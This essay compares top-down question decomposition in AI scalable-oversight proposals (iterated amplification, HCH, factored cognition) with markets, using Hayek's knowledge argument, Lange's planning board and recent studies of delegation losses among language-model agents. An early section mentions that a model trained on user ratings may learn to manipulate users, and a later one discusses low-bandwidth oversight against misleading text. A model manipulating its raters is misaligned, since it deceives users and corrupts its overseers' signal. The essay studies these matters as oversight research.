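# Dispersed knowledge: markets compared with top-down question decomposition

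## Two ways to divide a question among many minds

Decomposition means splitting a question or task into smaller ones, having separate people or programs answer them, and combining the answers. Managers and research groups do this every day. In AI safety, several proposals for scalable oversight (methods by which people can judge AI work that they could not judge unaided) use it too. A person or model called the asker breaks up a question that is too hard to answer or check in one go, and people or models called workers answer the pieces.

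A market also divides work among many minds, but it can do so without anyone deciding who does what. People offer to do things at a price, or bet money on what they believe, and others act on the resulting prices. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among many people, that no planner can gather it, and that prices let people act on it anyway. An asker who writes all the subquestions looks much like a planner, though how far the similarity goes depends on how each scheme works.

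### One round of iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) starts from the problem of obtaining a training signal, meaning the labels, scores or rewards that a program learns from. A computer can produce the signal for the game of Go by checking who won, and a person can supply it for recognising pictures. Neither method works well for designing a city's transit system, because no person can understand the whole design well enough to grade it, and evidence of how it performs arrives about ten years late. Developers then tend to fall back on something they can measure, such as how satisfied users say they are, and a model trained hard enough on that measure may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

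Iterated amplification is their way around this. A person never has to grade the whole task. They only have to split it and put the pieces back together, with copies of the model as helpers. Call the person H and the model X. One round goes like this:

1. H receives a question and writes a subquestion that would help. X answers it. H reads the answer, writes another subquestion, and so on for a fixed number of turns, then writes an answer to the original question. The system records every move.
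2. A second model studies these records and learns to predict what H would do: which subquestion H would ask next, and what final answer H would give.
3. This imitation of H takes over the asker's job and, with X as its worker, answers many more questions. The step saves human time, since H needs to demonstrate only the splitting and combining.
4. X trains on the resulting pairs of question and final answer, so that it learns to give in one go the answer that previously took an asker and several workers.

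The improved X then serves as the worker in the next round. (In practice the four steps run side by side.)

In one of the paper's test problems, a rule reshuffles 64 items, and the asker has to find where a given item ends up after 20 shuffles. The asker first asks where it ends up after 10. If the answer is position 37, the asker then asks where an item that starts at position 37 ends up after 10 shuffles, and passes that on as the final answer. The asker could not have written the second subquestion before the first answer came back. Decomposition in this form is therefore less rigid than a plan drawn up in advance, because the asker can follow up on what a worker reports, though not on what the worker leaves out.

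At the start, X answers at random and gives H no useful help. But H can answer some easy questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones for X to answer. X learns to answer the harder questions too, and the process repeats. If all goes well, X ends up approximating a very large team of copies of H. In an ideal case with ten subquestions per question, a model that starts out matching one person working alone matches a person with ten helpers after one round. After a second round, each helper has ten helpers of their own, which makes 110 in all, and after a third there are 1,110.

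Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems of the reshuffling kind, with a hand-written program in place of the human asker. X learned almost as fast as a model trained directly on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of demonstrated decompositions, while direct training needed tens of millions of worked answers. The researchers state that these experiments don't show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks at all.

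### HCH and factored cognition

This training aims at an ideal that Christiano had already named HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". A person answers a question with the help of a machine, and the machine answers any question exactly as that same person would if they had the machine. In effect, the person consults a copy of themselves, who can consult further copies, forming a tree with no fixed depth. The tree produces an answer if each person answers what they can and passes down only smaller questions, but not if everyone passes the question on unchanged. Nobody can build HCH, but it gives a definite meaning to "what this person would conclude with unlimited help". Christiano's early list of workable approximations included one in which a market predicts what the person would say, so markets and question decomposition have been linked for some time.

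HCH depends on the factored cognition hypothesis, which holds that many workers can do hard thinking together even if each sees only a small, self-contained part. The research organisation Ought introduced the idea in *Factored Cognition* with a thought experiment. A person with a computer has 15 minutes to answer a question and can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but runs so fast that its answer arrives at once. If every copy also has 100 copies of its own, 10,100 assistants can do a total of 2,525 hours of work before the first person's 15 minutes are up. No assistant spends more than 15 minutes on any part of the problem, and Ought wanted contributions from workers "who don't know the big picture".

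That ignorance is deliberate. When a person takes one explicit step with only a little context in view, a model can learn to imitate the record of that step, and another person can check it. Ought's *Factored Cognition* primer (2022) contrasts systems that people supervise step by step with systems that people supervise only by their final results, and places factored cognition in the first group. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a plain-language account of the same proposal, uses network security as an example. Hardly anyone can judge whether a large computer network is secure. But a person can split "defend a collection of servers and routers" into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact, and a person at the bottom of the tree can say whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

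The case for decomposition is that a person who cannot check the whole can check each small step. This case is a little weaker for iterated amplification, because training keeps only the question and the final answer and discards the tree, and the finished model may reach its answers in a quite different way. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage, because solving the pieces of an interesting problem independently can be much less efficient than treating the problem whole. But it means a person can check only the steps that produced the training data, not the steps the finished model takes. A system that runs the tree afresh for every question keeps its steps open to checking but takes longer. In early trials with human workers, Ought found that reading-comprehension questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours when decomposed.

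### Three things a market could do instead

Many current systems that assign several AI agents (models that can use tools and act on a task) to one job also rely on a central controller. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) describes this controller as deciding how to split the job, which agent gets each piece and what to do when a piece fails. Market schemes take some of these decisions away from the controller, but which ones depends on the scheme.

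Letting workers bid for a task changes who does the work, but not how the question is split. Someone posts a task, and workers name a price, sometimes with an estimate of how likely they are to succeed, before anyone gets the job. In the test market that Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built for *Diagon*, an AI agent posts a task and other agents submit sealed bids, each with a price and a written proposal. The poster picks one, inspects the finished work, and pays between half the winning bid and all of it.

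Auctioning the right to act next removes the need for a list of subtasks. Each worker knows how to make one kind of change to a problem, and at every step the workers bid for the right to make theirs. The winner earns any reward the change brings, plus what the next winner bids for the problem in its new state. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) develops a version of this for machine learning. That version is partly descended from Hayek, a program Baum described in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996). In Hayek, a new worker could enter the market if it looked likely to do better than its direct competitors.

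The other way is to bet on the answer. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if a stated claim proves true, so a price of 40 cents can be read as a 40% probability. Anyone who knows better can profit by trading until the price moves. Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* turns this into a training scheme in which one model predicts what a person will finally think about a question, and another is rewarded for showing the person information that shifts the prediction. When the prediction stops moving, it should reflect everything the second model could have brought up.

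### The scanner

Suppose a hospital has to decide whether to replace its scanner this year or wait. The asker, an administrator, writes three subquestions. How much does a new scanner cost now, and how much will it cost in a year? How often does the current one break down? How many patients will need it? The answers, all correct, are that the price will hold for a year, the scanner is out of action about four days a year, and the patient load is flat. The asker combines them and concludes that the hospital can wait.

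A technician in the basement knows that the supplier is about to stop selling a part. The next time that part fails, the scanner will be out of use for months, but none of the subquestions is about parts.

It would not help much if the technician happened to get the question about breakdowns. She would look up the log and correctly answer "four days a year". Under factored cognition she sees only the subquestion, so she cannot know that anyone is considering replacement. She would think the fact about the part was irrelevant and leave it out, and the asker does not know to ask about it.

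A careful asker has some defences. The 2018 paper's sample decomposition for a transit system includes an open-ended search for any risks or possible problems with each design, and the hospital's asker could add a similar item. That might be enough if the item reaches the technician and not a colleague in accounts. The technician might also mention the part in passing, and the asker could then ask about it in the next subquestion.

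The hospital also differs from the 2018 set-up in a way that favours decomposition. In that set-up, the workers are all copies of one model, trained only to solve the problem they receive. Christiano and colleagues note that this spares the asker the incentives, politics and conflicting preferences of a human organisation. If all the workers know the same things, none is in the technician's position. The scanner case applies when workers are different people, different models, or copies that have seen different documents.

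The hospital could instead use a market. If it only invites bids on the same three subquestions, the technician may win the one about breakdowns and still answer "four days a year". She could mention the part in the written proposal that goes with her bid, but nothing in the task prompts her to. Under an auction for the right to act next, she could buy the right to work on the case file, add a page about the part without being asked, and earn what the next bidder is willing to pay for the improved file. This works only if the other bidders recognise the page as an improvement.

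The hospital might set up a prediction market with a contract that pays $1 if the scanner is out of use for more than 30 days in the coming year. If the contract trades at 10 cents and the technician puts the chance of such an outage at 60%, she expects a profit of 50 cents on each contract she buys at that price, and she keeps buying as the price climbs. The administrator sees the price rise and learns that somebody knows something, but can't tell from the price what it is. In Hubinger's version, the second model is rewarded only if it shows the information, so the forecast would come with the reason for it. In both versions, somebody still has to choose the claim to bet on, and an administrator who has never thought about long outages may not think of this one.

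The schemes also have drawbacks. A bid is only as accurate as the worker's self-assessment, and Fradkin and Krishnan found that six recent language models misjudged both their chances of success on programming tasks and how much computation they would use. Liu and colleagues report persistent friction over payment in their test market, even where the work was good. A price also gives a person less to check than a tree of small steps does, and the question was decomposed to make the work easier to check.

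Does the asker's choice of subquestions exclude knowledge that a market would have included, and what are the drawbacks of using a market to include it? Knowledge is excluded if a worker has it, it would change the final answer, no subquestion covers it, and the worker has neither the means nor a reason to volunteer it. The drawbacks include the money and computing time spent, mistakes by workers who misjudge themselves when they bid or bet, and any loss in the ability of the person in charge to check the result.

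## Hayek's argument that a planner cannot gather the knowledge it needs

Hayek believed that central planners would always lack knowledge they need and would never think to ask for, just as the administrator lacks what the technician in the basement knows. His argument came out of the socialist calculation debate, in which economists disagreed about whether a state that owned all the mines, factories and machines could use them sensibly. Ludwig von Mises opened the debate in 1920 by arguing that it could not. He reasoned, according to *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (Cottrell and Cockshott, 1993), that once a state abolishes trade in machines and raw materials, they have no market prices, and that without prices a planner cannot work out the cheapest way to build a railway.

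But two other economists, Pareto and Barone, had already written down equations whose solution would give a socialist state the prices it needed. For a time, the dispute seemed to be about whether anyone could solve thousands of equations at once. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) accepted that a planner with all the relevant information would face only a problem of logic, but he objected that no planner could have that information.

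### The argument in steps

1. Nobody has all the facts that determine the best use of resources. Each person has a few of them, and what one person believes may contradict what another believes.
2. Many of these facts concern a particular time and place. A machine is standing idle, a ship is about to sail half-empty, or a warehouse has a surplus that could tide others over an interruption in supply.
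3. Such facts go out of date quickly. When one supplier fails to deliver, another has to step in at once.
4. A central planner has to work from statistics. To compile them, somebody has to count things as the same although they differ in location, quality and other ways, and a particular decision may depend on those differences.
5. So the decisions that depend on such facts should rest with the person who knows them, the "man on the spot".
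6. That person also needs to fit the decision in with everyone else's plans. For this it is enough to know how scarce each thing has become compared with other things, and prices provide that.

Hayek concludes that an economy uses more of what people know if it leaves decisions to the people on the spot, with prices to connect them, than if a central board collects the facts and issues orders.

Hayek is comparing two systems, and he doesn't claim that markets work perfectly. His argument is also limited to local knowledge. He concedes that a panel of well-chosen experts may be in the best position to command scientific knowledge, meaning knowledge of general rules. In a passage his followers seldom mention, he writes that people's local knowledge is of use only if the decisions are left to them or made with their "active coöperation". The essay therefore doesn't rule out a planner who consults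 people well, though Hayek says little about how to do this.

Premise 4 has weakened most over time, because a large shop chain can now record every sale in every branch and doesn't need to work from averages. Premise 6 makes this an argument for markets in particular. Scattered knowledge is a problem for everyone, and markets have an advantage only if prices connect people's decisions. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) adds that this requires institutions such as competition and property rights. It also gives a case where the connection is missing. In software development, knowledge of a product's ethical risks is scattered among the developers and managers who work on it, and nothing like a price brings it together.

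### Tin

Hayek illustrates premise 6 with tin. He supposes that somewhere in the world a new use for tin has come up or a source of it has disappeared, and he thinks it significant that the users of tin don't need to know which.

To illustrate the adjustment with invented numbers, suppose mines supply three firms with 100 tonnes of tin a month, until one mine closes and supply falls to 80 tonnes. A toy maker uses 20 tonnes and could switch to plastic for an extra $3 per kilogram of tin saved. A cannery uses 30 tonnes and could switch to aluminium for an extra $8 per kilogram. An electronics firm uses 50 tonnes, and doing without would cost it $40 per kilogram.

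1. The closed mine's customers offer other mines more money for tin. Apart from the miners, they are the only people who need to know about the closure.
2. The price rises for everybody. Until it has risen by $3, all three firms keep ordering as before, and together they want 20 tonnes more than the mines can supply.
3. Once the rise passes $3, plastic is the cheaper choice for the toy maker, which stops buying tin. Its 20 tonnes make up the shortfall. The price settles somewhere between $3 and $8 above its old level, and the other two firms carry on.
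4. The toy maker's orders push up the price of plastic a little. Other users of plastic cut back or switch to something else, whose price then rises in turn.

The switch costs the toy maker $60,000 a month. A planner who didn't know the firms' costs might cut everyone's supply by a fifth, and the firms would then together lose $460,000 a month, nearly all of it at the electronics firm. A planner who did know the three costs could get the same result as the market by cutting off the toy maker. But a real economy has far more than three firms, their costs keep changing, and the toy maker may not have worked out what plastic would cost until tin became expensive.

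The price of tin does not show why tin is scarce. The cause hardly matters when a toy maker is deciding how much tin to use this week, but it matters a good deal when the toy maker is considering new moulds for plastic, since the mine may have closed for good or may reopen in a month. Hayek holds that causes are of no interest to users beyond their effect on the users' own surroundings. This claim seems too hasty for any decision whose results will last for years.

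### Three claims about what a planner cannot gather

The claim that a planner cannot gather the knowledge it needs may mean three different things, and a reply to one may not answer the others.

Hayek's claim may mean that the knowledge takes too much time and effort to send. The toy maker knows what plastic would cost and could report it, but so could a million other firms, and many of the reports would be out of date before anyone acted on them. Much of the 1945 essay is about this problem. More computing power would directly address it, along with the cheap sensors and fast networks the planner would need to supply the data.

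Hayek's argument may mean that people cannot put the knowledge into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge and said that we know more than we can tell. Kiesling, in *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*, gives the example of riding a bicycle, which most people can do without knowing the physics of balance. Hayek, in *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (a 1968 lecture, translated in 2002), says that much of what people know in their work is an ability to detect certain conditions, and that they could not recite this knowledge in detail or report it to a government agency. A faster computer does not help if people cannot report what they know. Machine learning might, because a program can learn from records of what a skilled person did without anyone having to describe the skill. But the records also have to include whatever the person was reacting to, such as the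 sound of a machine that is about to fail.

Hayek's claim may also mean that the knowledge does not exist until competition brings it out. He argues that economic competition, like a race, makes sense because nobody knows the outcome in advance. People find out through competition which things are goods, which goods are scarce, and how valuable they are. Kiesling asks what you would pay for a can of sparkling water. You probably couldn't say if asked out of the blue, but you find out at the airport when you choose between a $1.99 can and a free drinking fountain. Witt (2013), in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, likewise distinguishes between using dispersed knowledge and creating new knowledge, both of which Hayek's followers credit to markets.

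Computing power cannot retrieve a fact that nobody knows yet. A planner could try to produce such facts by running trials, or by giving people real choices and seeing what they do, but it would then be doing part of what a market does. Hayek allowed in the lecture that an economy would produce more if all the knowledge that anyone had or could acquire were in one place and somebody could enter it into a computer, but he did not think there was any known way to gather it.

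Hayek accepts an awkward consequence of his discovery claim. If competition is worth having only where nobody knows the facts beforehand, nobody can check how many of those facts it has found. An experimenter could set up a test using facts known in advance, but Hayek thought the result would be of little interest and probably not worth the cost. He relies instead on the history of civilisation, which he thinks clearly shows that societies with competition discover more. This evidence is weak because those societies also differed from others in many other ways. He also dismisses staged tests too readily. An experimenter can give a fact to one of twenty participants and compare how often a market and a planner use it. Such a test would reveal little about undiscovered facts, but it is directly relevant to facts that someone has and nobody asks for.

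### Lange's planning board

In a two-part essay of 1936 and 1937, the economist Oskar Lange had proposed a way to avoid solving the equations, which he restated in *The Computer and the Market* (1967). A planning board starts with arbitrary prices. It raises the price of anything for which demand exceeds supply, lowers the price where supply exceeds demand, and repeats this until the two match.

In the tin shortage, the board would receive orders for 100 tonnes at the old price, find that it had only 80 to deliver, and raise the price. When the rise passed $3, the toy maker would drop out and orders would equal supply. The board would not need to know why the mine had closed or what plastic costs. This is a strong reply to the claim that knowledge is too hard to send, because Lange's board, like Hayek's market, needs little of it to be sent. By 1945 the two sides agreed that a complex economy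 needs prices of some kind.

One Hayekian reply is that the board's price list is too coarse and changes too slowly. Each line on the list covers goods that differ in place and time. For example, tin at the port today is worth more to some buyers than tin at an inland depot next month. A private seller can change one price this afternoon, while a board that revises its list every month keeps prices rigid in between, and Hayek says that prices convey information less well as they grow more rigid. This objection is serious for a board with clerks and paper forms, but much weaker for one with a computer that can reprice every item at every depot each hour.

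The other reply to Lange concerns discovery. In Cottrell and Cockshott's summary, Don Lavoie, a historian of the debate, holds that the two sides were addressing different problems. Lange showed how to balance supply and demand when conditions stay fixed, while Mises and Hayek were concerned with how an economy adjusts as technologies and tastes change, and with who finds the new methods. For example, someone has to think of making toys from plastic, and someone has to risk money on it. Bowles, in *Friedrich Hayek's Economy of Knowledge*, describes a price in Hayek's account as both a message about scarcity and a motivation to act on it. Under Lange's board, the manager of the toy factory learns about scarcity from the price, but whether he gains anything by acting on it depends on how the state pays him. The board could offer him a share of the savings, but the more it lets managers keep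 their gains and bear their losses, the more its economy resembles the market economy it was meant to replace.

By the later essay, Lange thought his own board was out of date. He wrote that his answer to Hayek would now be "so what's the trouble?", because an electronic computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He called the market a slow computing device of the pre-electronic age.

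This proposal is weaker in one respect than the one from the 1930s. The board could find the right price of tin without knowing any firm's costs, because the firms used that knowledge when they decided how much to order. The computer can't begin without the $3, the $8 and the $40. On Lavoie's reading, the trouble was always that nobody could set up the equations, not that there were too many to solve. Lange himself kept some room for the market. He conceded that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer, and that where a computer forecast what consumers would buy, their actual purchases would still have to confirm the forecast.

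Cottrell and Cockshott, who defend socialist planning, reject Lavoie's reading and insist that computing matters. They point out that a controller can find good solutions without reducing everything to one unit of account such as money. A butterfly, for example, weighs the energy that each wing movement would use against the nectar it might reach, though its nervous system does no arithmetic. This is a good answer to Mises, who thought that complex choices needed arithmetic. It doesn't help much against Hayek, because a butterfly's nerves already connect its eyes to its wings, while the planner has no such connection to the people who have the knowledge it needs.

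### When prices mislead

Lange also criticized the market's performance as a computer. He wrote that it reacts late, overshoots, and may never settle. He cited the business cycle and the cobweb cycle as examples. In a cobweb cycle, a high price one season leads producers to grow too much the next, so the price collapses and they then grow too little. Each price change also makes some people richer and others poorer, for reasons that may have nothing to do with what they did.

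Prices can also go wrong when buyers try to guess what is behind them. In Hayek's tin example, prices work well because every buyer responds either to a fact the buyer knows or to a price that reflects such a fact. But suppose a dealer sees the price of tin go up, takes this as a sign that somebody knows of a shortage, and buys a few tonnes to store. The price rises again, and the next dealer takes the new rise as further evidence. Both are acting sensibly given what they know, but soon the price mostly reflects what dealers think other dealers know. The more informative prices are, the more reason people have to trade on such guesses.

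Hayek's best reply is in the 1968 lecture, where he says it is unfair to compare the market with an ideal that nobody knows how to reach, and that it should be compared with other available methods. A dealer who buys tin on a false alarm also loses money when the price falls back, so dealers have a reason to look into the cause before they buy. These points are enough to defend markets against a ban on competition, but they don't show that the price is right at any particular moment. Someone who has to act on a single day's price can't tell from the price alone whether a mine has closed or a rumour has spread.

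Lange's argument is stronger for investment. Present prices reflect present conditions, which a large investment changes. Nobody wanted television sets before there was a television industry, so no price could have shown in advance that people would buy them. Lange concluded that planners should take long-term investment out of the market, choose a goal such as the growth of national income, and have a computer work out shadow prices for the years ahead. A shadow price is how much one more unit of a scarce resource would add to the goal. A Hayekian can reply that the planners wouldn't know whether people would want television either. In a market, several firms can back different guesses with their own money, so a wrong guess ruins one firm instead of the national plan.

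### Whether AI lets a centre gather local knowledge

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI that can do all the cognitive work people do would weaken two obstacles to central control. AI can turn local knowledge into data that a headquarters can own and copy, and it can process far more of that data than any group of managers could. A shopkeeper may once have known better than any distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's head office can now learn such things from its sales records.

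Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. Each manager decides how much effort to put into things that no contract can specify, such as learning the neighbourhood's tastes. The three then split the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds over every order in which the parties could join. The parameter λ is how many times more a manager's extra effort yields when headquarters runs both cafés together, and α is the fraction of the ordinary yield that a manager could earn without headquarters.

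Three parties can join in six orders. In two of these the manager comes last, and what she adds is the same whoever owns the cafés. In one order she joins headquarters before the other manager arrives. If headquarters owns both cafés, her extra effort there adds λ, and if she owns her own it adds 1. In the remaining three orders she joins before headquarters does, and her effort adds α if she owns her café and nothing if she doesn't. Her incentive is therefore stronger under central ownership when λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to

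λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters also has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership certainly does better above this threshold and may do better below it. If a manager alone could earn 20% of the ordinary yield, the threshold is 1.6.

This argument assumes that headquarters can use the cafés without the managers' knowledge. If the manager alone can hold the knowledge of her neighbourhood, and the café is worthless without it, central ownership brings no coordination gain. It only weakens her incentive, so local ownership does better. This is the paper's version of Hayek's argument. If AI turns her knowledge into something that headquarters can own, the first result applies again.

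To represent limited processing, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig let the chain have N cafés, of which headquarters can keep track of only K. For managers who are all alike, the threshold becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten cafés and α still at 0.2, λ has to exceed about 6.2 if headquarters can keep track of two cafés, and only about 1.24 if it can keep track of all ten.

The model leaves out one reason Hayek's planner makes mistakes, which is that people already know things that never reach the decision. In the model, all three parties end up working together with everything they know, under both local and central ownership. Central ownership does damage only because it gives the manager less reason to learn about her neighbourhood.

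The evidence in the paper comes mostly from retailing. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers chose what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers' share of the market rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. These trends are consistent with Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument, as they say, but most are older than the AI in question. A rise in market share also doesn't show that head offices make better decisions than shop managers did. In a more direct test they mention, Anthropic let a language model run a small online shop in 2025, and the shop failed to make a profit.

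People still read faces and voices better than machines do and cope better with rare cases for which there is little data. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge these advantages but expect them to shrink as AI improves.

The most practical objection comes from *Context Engineering*, a newsletter essay by cpwalker, who builds AI systems for legal work. In the model, knowledge is either available only to the manager or fully usable by headquarters, and transferring it takes no work. In practice, somebody has to decide what to record and what to show the AI system for each task. The essay describes a start-up that accepted risky contract terms in its first three years to win customers. An AI system that learns from all those contracts will treat the risky terms as company policy. Only a lawyer who was there knows which ones to ignore, so gathering the knowledge takes local knowledge too. cpwalker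 concedes that this problem would be temporary if experts could train their judgement into a model, but doubts they can, because local facts keep changing after the training ends.

Another example in the same essay supports central analysis. The writer built a system to analyse hundreds of sales conversations and found that customers in one part of the market were describing the same unmet need in almost the same words. No salesperson had noticed, because the pattern didn't show in any single call. Hayek wrote about knowledge that somebody on the spot already has, whereas this pattern could only be found by analysing the calls centrally.

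In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the paper, Goldfarb accepts that AI can make tacit knowledge portable but questions which way that knowledge will move. In a franchise, headquarters often has the hard-to-explain skills, in marketing and supply chains, while the local manager follows a manual. If AI gives those skills to a restaurant owner, she may no longer need the chain. The direction therefore depends on who originally had the scarce knowledge and on how widely AI spreads.

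None of this refutes the claim that some knowledge arises only when people face a choice. Kiesling argues that AI can find patterns in past choices but has no access to what people would learn about their own wants in a new situation. Walmart's sales records are valuable because they show what shoppers chose to buy at the prices they saw, when they were spending their own money and could have gone to other shops. Head office can gather these records because it operates inside a market. A planner who replaced all the shops would need another source for this information. Lange, despite his confidence in computers, kept a market for consumer goods.

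## What is lost when one mind writes all the subquestions

Hayek's planner has no practical way to collect what people on the spot know. An asker deals with far fewer people and can question them directly, so a fact that one of them knows can reach the final answer. It can still get lost in three ways. The asker may not know there is anything to ask about. The worker may receive a subquestion with no hint of its purpose, so she can't tell which of the things she knows are relevant. And her answer may leave out something she noticed, because nobody asked for it.

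*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models lost information in these ways. Each request was for a short list of facts, such as the release years of five books or the economic growth rates of four countries. In one arrangement, a single model searched the web for the whole list. In another, an asker without web access gave the items to workers (fresh copies of the same model with a search tool) and saw only their final answers.

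One list of books included *The Calamity Club*, which came out after the asker's training data ended. The asker mistook it for a film and asked a worker for the release year of the best-known film with that title. The other titles on the list were all books, but the worker never saw the list, so it had little reason to question the request. In another case, the asker told a worker to get growth rates from the World Bank's website. The site blocks automated programs from opening the page, but the worker's answer didn't mention this. The asker kept sending the same request, which failed each time for the same reason.

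Information can also be lost when the asker rejects a worker's correct answer. One worker reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the asker misremembered the year as 2022 and concluded that the worker was wrong.

Stojanovska and colleagues ran 32 comparisons, covering four models, four kinds of fact, and facts from before and after the models' training data ended. An asker that had to delegate every item did worse than the single model in 21 comparisons and better in 10. An asker that could also answer from memory did worse in 22 and better in 7. Most of the loss in accuracy was on newer facts. The single model and the asker that had to delegate both averaged 77% on older facts, but on newer ones the single model averaged 75% and the asker 66%. The largest drop was for GPT-5 on recent growth rates, from 89% to 35%.

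The askers didn't lack resources, since their workers could do twice as much searching and reading as the single model. For five books, the single model could run up to 10 searches and open up to 15 pages. The asker could call on workers up to ten times, with two searches and three pages per call, for a total of up to 20 searches and 30 pages.

These tasks also make the asker's job easier, because the request already lists what to find out. The hospital administrator with the ageing scanner has to come up with that list alone. According to *SearchSwarm* (2026), a delegator has to judge when to delegate, how to scope each subtask, what context a worker needs and how to fit the results together. In the web-search tests, the scope of each subtask was obvious, but the askers still made mistakes in giving context and combining results.

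A fact is more likely to be lost in a deeper tree, because each level adds another summary that might omit it. If each person includes a given fact in their summary 90% of the time, a fact that has to pass through five summaries reaches the top 59% of the time.

### How much a worker may see

Whoever sets up a tree of workers can limit how much text each worker reads. Under high-bandwidth oversight, a worker may read many pages and apply ordinary judgement to them. Under low-bandwidth oversight, a worker sees only a short message, perhaps a sentence or two, and replies with another. The tight limit is for safety, because a long text may contain an argument or a trick that misleads its reader in a way nobody foresaw. There are far fewer possible short messages, so people can test in advance how workers respond to many of them.

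How much is lost also depends on the limit on what each worker can read and write. A worker who reads the whole request can see that the other titles are books and suspect that the asker has mistaken a book for a film, which a worker who gets only one sentence can't do. A one-sentence reply also has little room for anything except the answer. Some skills can't be used at all under the limit. Translators who each see one word at a time can't tell whether "bank" means the side of a river or a place to keep money, no matter how many of them are hired.

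Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, work out how much is lost to such limits in simple planning problems. In one, two specialists each know the only time slot in which their provider is free, and a coordinator must find out whether the slots match. Suppose there are 100 slots, numbered 00 to 99, and each specialist may send one digit. If both send the first digit, and both digits are 3, a match is still possible in ten slots, and the coordinator may need as many as ten yes-or-no checks of the providers' records. If one specialist sends the first digit and the other sends the second, say 3 and 7, a match is possible only in slot 37, and two checks are always enough to confirm it or rule it out.

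Either way, the coordinator receives two digits. The better pair depends on whether the coordinator wants to limit the average number of checks or the maximum. If the slots are random and unrelated, the two first digits will differ nine times out of ten and rule out a match immediately. Using the first digits therefore takes fewer checks on average, but more in the worst case.

Harder thinking can't make up for what the reports leave out. Suppose both first digits are 3, the two providers do share a slot, and all ten slots are equally likely. With *h* slots left and *q* checks allowed, the coordinator can name the right slot with a probability of at most

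(*q* + 1) / *h*.

Three checks give at most 4/10, however long the coordinator reasons. To do better, the coordinator needs a different report or another look at the records.

Another example from Ao and colleagues more closely resembles choosing a subquestion. A service centre can handle eleven of its twelve appointments and needs an outside provider for the last one. The coordinator can ask a specialist whether a particular provider is free, or whether any provider is free. A yes to the narrow question completes the plan immediately. A yes to the broad question is more likely, but someone then has to look up the provider's name in the record. Ao and colleagues prove that if the reports are designed to complete as many plans as possible immediately, there is no limit to how much more work it can take to complete the rest.

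In all these problems, the coordinator already knows every possible state of the records and only has to learn which one is real. The mathematics therefore applies to information that answers leave out, but not to cases where the asker never thinks of the question.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a more general measure of what a message loses, the conditional mutual information I(*Y*; *H* | *M*). Here *Y* is the right answer, *H* is all the information that existed before anyone summarised it, and *M* is the message that reaches the person who decides. It measures how much more that person would learn about *Y* by also seeing *H*. Even a very short message loses nothing if what it omits has no bearing on the answer. If *M* leaves two answers equally likely and *H* would settle which is right, the message has lost one bit. If *H* would only make one of them 90% likely, the loss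 is about 0.53 bits.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* also cites a proof that a network of delegates who bring in no new information cannot beat a single ideal reasoner who sees everything. So splitting a question can help only because the workers can find out things the asker doesn't know, or because no real asker can read everything and reason perfectly about it.

### Polanyi's jigsaw

Workers in such a tree usually can't see one another's work either. Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, thought that this alone could ruin a joint effort. He begins with a group of women shelling peas, who would shell just as many if they sat in separate rooms. He then imagines a giant jigsaw puzzle that several helpers have to finish as fast as possible, and compares ways of organising them:

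- The helpers share out the pieces equally and work apart. This fails, because few of the pieces that any one helper holds fit together.
- Each helper gets a complete duplicate set, and they combine their results at the end. They do little better than the best of them would have done alone.
- They all work on one puzzle in sight of each other. Each piece that one helper fits shows the others what has become possible, and whoever first sees the next move makes it.

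Polanyi's jigsaw example is a strong argument against dividing a problem once and for all when its parts depend on one another. But an asker doesn't have to hand out pieces at random. Factored cognition is a bet that people can split hard questions into parts that can be worked on separately, and the jigsaw shows only that this fails when they divide a question badly. Polanyi also overstates his case when he claims that putting one person in charge would reduce the group's effectiveness to that person's own. A director who assigns the sky to one helper and the castle to another still has two people looking for pieces that fit.

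Polanyi's argument about science itself is harder to answer. He argues that scientists working in isolation would soon run out of the problems suggested by their starting information, because new problems come from other people's results. In a decomposition tree, an answer goes back to the asker, and only the asker can turn it into the next question, even though another worker might have thought of a better one.

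Polanyi thinks people can coordinate in this way without prices, and he calls the market "a special case" of mutual adjustment. Traders adjust to prices, which also give them a reason to economise, while scientists adjust to published results and care about professional standards. A shared workspace might therefore preserve much of what a tree of subquestions loses, without any bidding. It might also work without one person who can judge the whole. Polanyi points out that each scientist can judge work in neighbouring fields and that these neighbourhoods overlap, so standards stay comparable from astronomy to medicine even though nobody is competent in every field between them.

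Unlike most problems, a jigsaw lets anyone see at a glance whether two pieces fit. A shared workspace is less useful if it takes a long time to understand what the last person did.

### Two experiments with people

A relay programming experiment in 2018 tested something like this. Between September and November, a small team working with Ought recruited 103 programmers to solve mathematical puzzles that require some code. Each player spent ten minutes on a puzzle, writing notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. Then a new player who hadn't seen any of it took over. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

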